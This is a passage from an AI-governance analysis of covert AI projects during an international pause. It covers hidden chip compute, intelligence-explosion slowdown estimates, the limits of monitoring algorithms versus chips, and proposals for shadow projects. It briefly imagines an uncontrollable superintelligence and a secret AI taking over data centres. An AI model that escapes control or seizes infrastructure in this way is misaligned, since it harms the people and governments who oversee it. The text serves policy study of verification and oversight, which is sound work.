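| Staff | A few dozen engineers who have never trained a frontier model | Several hundred experienced researchers |
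| Existing models | Published ones | A stolen copy of the best model from before the pause |

Both projects would reduce the invented country's coverage by five percentage points.

### What 100,000 chips could do in a year

Suppose that the 100,000 chips are H100s and run all year at 40% of their rated speed, the same assumption as before:

100,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (365 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

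Under Scher and colleagues' faster assumptions, the total would be about 3 × 10^27. Even the lower figure is 1,300 times the limit in the MIRI draft and about 400 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

A comparison with the best models is less exact. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) points out that most developers of well-known commercial models do not publish their training FLOP, so outsiders have to estimate it. Figures in Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) imply that training a frontier model in 2025 took roughly 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. The hidden chips could therefore complete between 13 and 130 such runs in a year, though fewer at the size of the newest models, which probably took more compute.

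A real project would get less out of its chips than this. It would spend much of its computing on experiments, some of its large runs would fail, and scattered chips might work together poorly. But a FLOP total can also understate the danger. If algorithms kept tripling in efficiency each year, after three years the same chips could achieve in a year what would take about 3.5 × 10^28 FLOP with today's methods. *Data-Centric AI Governance* adds that smaller models trained on smaller datasets can sometimes set the frontier of capability.

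A project that starts with a good model can skip the most expensive training run. With 100,000 chips, it would take about 42 minutes to pass the MIRI draft's 10^23 FLOP limit on further training. A project without a copy of the best model could imitate it through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic says distillation and evasion of export controls have let Chinese developers stay close behind American ones, though it has a stake in this claim because it competes with those developers and wants tighter controls. In a pause, distillation would mainly help a project catch up with lawful models, and the project would need to do its own research to get far beyond them.

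Hidden chips also age. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, earlier generations of AI chips remained in use for frontier training for roughly four years, though chips can keep computing after that until they break. If half of the surviving chips failed every five years and the project could not replace them, its total computation could never exceed about seven times that of its first year, or 9 × 10^27 FLOP. That limit would hold back a project that relied on computing alone, but the project would lose only about 13% of its chips each year, so even modest improvements in its algorithms would more than make up for the loss.

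Those improvements need skilled people. One member of the MIRI team's gut estimate is that if the top 500 researchers stopped frontier work, progress in algorithms would fall to perhaps a third of its current rate. If that is roughly right, inspectors could learn a lot by keeping track of those 500 people. Tracking them would become less useful as AI systems took over more of the research, which is one of MIRI's main reasons for wanting an agreement soon.

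### How much would a shortage of chips slow a project down?

Much of the fear about covert projects concerns an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and build better systems, which then do the research faster. To attempt this, a covert project would need chips to run both the AI systems and their experiments.

The AI Futures Project's best guess is that an intelligence explosion would go six times slower with a tenth of the research computing, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 (*Plan A*). The figure comes from the group's model of AI progress, not an experiment. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

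In the group's scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has about 200 million. About half of the 200 million do AI research, so the covert project has about 200 times less research computing than everyone else combined. No single competitor has all of that computing, however. According to a reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* that appears to come from the AI Futures team, the project would have about 30 times less computing than the leading laboratories had before the deal.

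The next table extends the estimate to these cases, on the assumption that each tenfold cut slows progress sixfold. A cut by a factor of *r* then slows progress by a factor of 6 raised to the power log₁₀ *r*.

| Cut in research computing | Slowdown at the low end (3.5) | Best guess (6) | High end (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.5 times | 6 times | 8 times |
| 30 times | 6 times | 14 times | 22 times |
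| 200 times | 18 times | 62 times | 120 times |

If an intelligence explosion would take a leading laboratory one year, a project with one-thirtieth of the computing power would need about 14 years. This is consistent with the AI Futures team's calculation, reported in *Introducing Plan A*, that the hidden chips would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. At the low end of the range, though, the project would need only six years, and a pause might have to last much longer than that.

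This calculation measures time from when the project has AI systems that can do most of the research. A project without such systems would also need time to build them, unless it stole them.

The reply apparently from AI Futures gives a covert project about a 10% chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. A reader on the AI Futures Project blog quotes the scenario's conclusion that a covert project would not be worth attempting because its chance of victory is below 10%. The reader objects that China could want to slow America down for its own sake. China would then gain from signing the deal even if its secret project failed, and might start one despite the poor odds. The objection seems right, at least for a government that does not expect severe punishment if other countries find the project.

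### Can 16 chips produce a better algorithm?

The estimate of the slowdown concerns research that uses a lot of computing, but some important discoveries have needed very little. Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 innovations in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, that were behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and the earlier models they were based on. For each innovation, he added up the FLOP used in the experiments in the paper that introduced it and calculated the combined speed of the hardware.

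Developing the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, including all the comparison models in the original paper. At the useful speed assumed above, a single H100 could repeat that work in about 28 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Most of these were faster ways to do the same mathematics, so their inventors could show they worked without training a whole model. Some still needed many chips for a short time. For example, developing ZeRO, a method of dividing a model's training across many chips, took hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

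Barnett found that about half of the innovations would have fitted under a limit of eight H100s. MIRI reads his results as showing that about two-thirds used less computing power than 16 H100s, and that about two-thirds used less than 10^22 FLOP. Monitoring starts at these thresholds under MIRI's own draft, so its chip rules would have blocked only about a third of the innovations. MIRI openly reports this finding, which weakens the case for relying on its chip limits alone.

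Barnett lists several reasons for caution:

- He counted only the experiments in published papers. Failed attempts could have used far more computing, although researchers short of chips might also have managed with less.
- He studied the paper that introduced each idea, and usually not the later work that showed whether it helped large models.
- He left out the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and everything that developers do after pre-training, including training models to reason.
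- Some papers did not give enough information about their hardware or FLOP.

The computing used to develop new ideas is also growing. Among innovations that used a significant number of operations (FLOP), that number grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 3.4. If the trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and the median for those using significant FLOP would be 10^24 FLOP. A limit of 16 chips might therefore block a larger share of new ideas than of old ones. A project with 100,000 hidden chips would be little affected, because it could run 100 experiments at once with 1,000 chips each.

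### Why an idea may still need a large test

An algorithm that improves a small model may not help a large one, and may even make its training fail. Developers therefore usually test an idea on small models and, if it helps, test it again at larger sizes before risking an expensive run. Barnett's data mostly cover the small-model tests. Someone with 16 chips might have a dozen promising ideas but no way to learn which work at scale.

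The MIRI draft's list of approved methods would make the later steps harder. If a covert team used an unapproved technique in a large run on monitored chips, inspectors might see it in the code, so the team would have to use hidden chips.

The need for large tests should be good protection against a small group, but much weaker protection against a government with a big hidden stock of chips. Sixteen H100s would need about five years for a test at 10^24 FLOP, while 100,000 chips could finish one a hundred times larger in 29 days.

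How much progress depends on large tests is an open question. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario estimates that about 90% does, but the comment gives no evidence. The AI Futures team lists the question among those that need more research, because the answer determines whether restrictions on algorithms can work. Barnett's results do not contradict the 90% figure, since an idea that takes little compute to discover can still need a large test to confirm it.

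### Should a pause limit algorithms or chips?

The MIRI draft restricts both chips and algorithms. Negotiators who thought this too burdensome could rely mainly on one or the other. After an initial halt, Plan A lets developers build many more lawful chips but tightly restricts new algorithms. The opposite design would restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve. One contributor to the Plan A scenario guesses that heavy limits on chips would in many cases give 15 to 30 more years on their own.

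| | More chips, restricted algorithms | Restricted chips, better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Covert project's share of all computing | Falls as the lawful stock grows | Stays about the same, or rises if lawful chips wear out faster than owners replace them |
| What it can copy from lawful research | Little, if the restrictions work | Any new method that leaks |
| What inspectors mainly check | Which methods developers use | Where chips and chip factories are |
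| If the agreement fails | A very large stock is ready for forbidden work | The stock is smaller, but the algorithms are better |

The best argument for letting lawful computing grow is that it would shrink the hidden share. In the scenario, 500,000 hidden chips are 0.25% of the world total. If the lawful stock then grew a hundredfold, their share would fall to 0.0025%. An intelligence explosion on the hidden chips would start far behind, and a rival would have enormous resources to respond with.

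But the 500,000 chips could still do as much work as before. Their falling share would do little to reassure a government that shared MIRI's view, because a superintelligence that nobody could control would be dangerous no matter how many lawful chips existed elsewhere.

Restrictions on algorithms matter to a covert project because it can copy a method far more easily than it can obtain a chip. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let an AI keep learning while it works. The plan's rules on open research make the result visible to everyone, and it would be "a huge gift" to any covert project. Regulators can forbid lawful developers to use the method, but a covert project would still know how to use it.

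They may also disagree about whether to forbid it. In the scenario, the American and Chinese presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other before they agree on a ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such disputes, although each country could destroy much of the other's computing if they failed to reach agreement. An AI Futures author replied that the plan would still be a significant improvement on the present, and invited better proposals.

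A critic in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario imagines a less dramatic failure, in which an Indian company publishes a paper on making its model more pleasant to use but omits important details. Academics suspect that the method also made the model more capable. By the time the American regulator raises the matter with India, companies elsewhere have copied the method, and nobody thinks it is worth a diplomatic crisis. The critic doubts that this kind of regulation could slow progress more than twofold, and is more confident that governments could control chips, factories and lithography machines, which are physical objects.

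That critic would go further and dismantle the supply chain for advanced chips. The AI Futures author replied that 100,000 hidden chips would then matter more. By 2040 the covert project might have improved its algorithms ten- or a hundredfold, while lawful projects had made no progress, and might be a few years from automating its research. The critic answered that most of the project's chips would have broken by then, that spies would probably have found it, and that a secret AI could do less harm in a world without huge data centres and robot factories to take over. Neither side could prove its forecast, and the AI Futures author admitted that the answer was not obvious.

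Limits on chips look easier to verify reliably than limits on research, because inspectors can count chips but would struggle to agree on which ideas are dangerous. But if only chips were limited, lawful developers would keep improving their algorithms, and a covert project could copy better ones each year unless the developers could keep them secret.

### What happens to the lawful chips if the agreement fails?

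In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, raises a different objection to letting lawful computing grow. He compares the growing stock of lawful chips to dry wood piled near a fire, because if the agreement failed, governments and companies could use all those chips for the work that the pause had prevented.

He calculates from the scenario that the world's computing grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. He assumes each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, a little below AI Futures' best guess of six. An explosion that would once have taken a year would then take about two weeks in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times faster). Violators could also use all the algorithms that researchers had published and regulators had banned.

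The shortest of these times is hard to believe, because some steps in research take a fixed time (a point made in one reply to *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*). If an experiment needs a week to give a result, more chips will not speed it up. But even a tenfold speed-up would reduce a year of research to about five weeks, leaving governments little time to notice and respond.

AI Futures proposes making the new computing reversible. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, so that either government could destroy the other's without starting a world war. Each country's chips would also need regular permission from the other to keep running.

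Forethought doubts that this threat would be credible. If detecting a violation or destroying the violator's chips took even a few days, the violator might already have finished its intelligence explosion or copied its new models elsewhere. The victim of the violation would also have to accept losing its own data centres in return. Fear of retaliation, which deters nuclear attacks, might therefore deter governments from enforcing the agreement.

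Davidson therefore leans towards limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly. If that proved dangerous, governments could add chips later, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy valuable data centres they had already built. He concedes that growth through computing is probably safer in one respect, because developers could use large models whose reasoning people can read, and that better software would leak to covert projects. To reduce the leaks, he would strengthen security and favour algorithms that work well only on very large numbers of chips or on specialised hardware.

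The objection applies on a smaller scale to the MIRI draft, which lets existing chips keep running today's models under monitoring. The invented country has 1,700,000 monitored chips, 17 times its estimated hidden stock. If the country left the agreement or took over the monitored chips in an emergency, they would add much more to a forbidden project than the hidden ones. According to a reply apparently from AI Futures, the deal has about a 50% chance of dissolving or becoming significantly weaker by 2040, five times the chance that a covert project would reach expert level undetected. Given those numbers, negotiators should worry at least as much about how lawful chips could be used after the agreement as about how hidden chips could be used during it.

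### Should inspectors run an imitation of a covert project?

Ten years into a pause, nobody outside a covert project would know how much it could have achieved. One proposal is for an international authority to run a closely supervised project, sometimes called a shadow project, with only as many chips as it expects a covert project to have. If the shadow project made little progress in five years, governments could worry less about small gaps in monitoring. If it progressed quickly, they would know they needed stricter limits.

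A member of the MIRI team discusses the idea in MIRI's post on covert projects without taking a side. Sometimes it seems to them like the tests in which security experts try to break into their own systems, and at other times like a plan for "the good guys" to "chase a ghost off a cliff". The project would do the research that the pause forbids, and it might produce the uncontrollable system that the pause is meant to prevent. If international supervision could make such work safe, there would be less need for a pause, since governments could let developers continue under the same supervision.

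The results could also spread. If American and Chinese officials jointly supervised the shadow project and it found a very efficient algorithm, both governments would know how to use it on hidden chips. A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion raised this problem about another plan for joint oversight, and it applies equally here. A covert team that might have needed years to find the algorithm on its own might then need only one well-placed informant to get it.

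Even a shadow project that carefully imitated a covert one would be a single trial. A real covert project might have better researchers, more luck or a stolen model, so slow progress in the shadow project would not prove that the real one was slow. The authority would also have to choose how many chips to use. In the invented country, the estimate of missing chips runs from zero to 296,000, and a shadow project using 296,000 would advance forbidden work further than one using 100,000.

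In a safer version, researchers would try to rediscover old results. They could start with methods from several years ago and a fixed number of chips, and the authority could measure how much computing they needed to match an existing model. This would add little to what anyone could build, and it could test whether small experiments predict which methods work at scale. But the researchers would already know roughly which ideas had succeeded, so they would waste less time on failures than a team working on something new. The results would therefore probably overestimate the speed of a covert project, which is safer than underestimating it.
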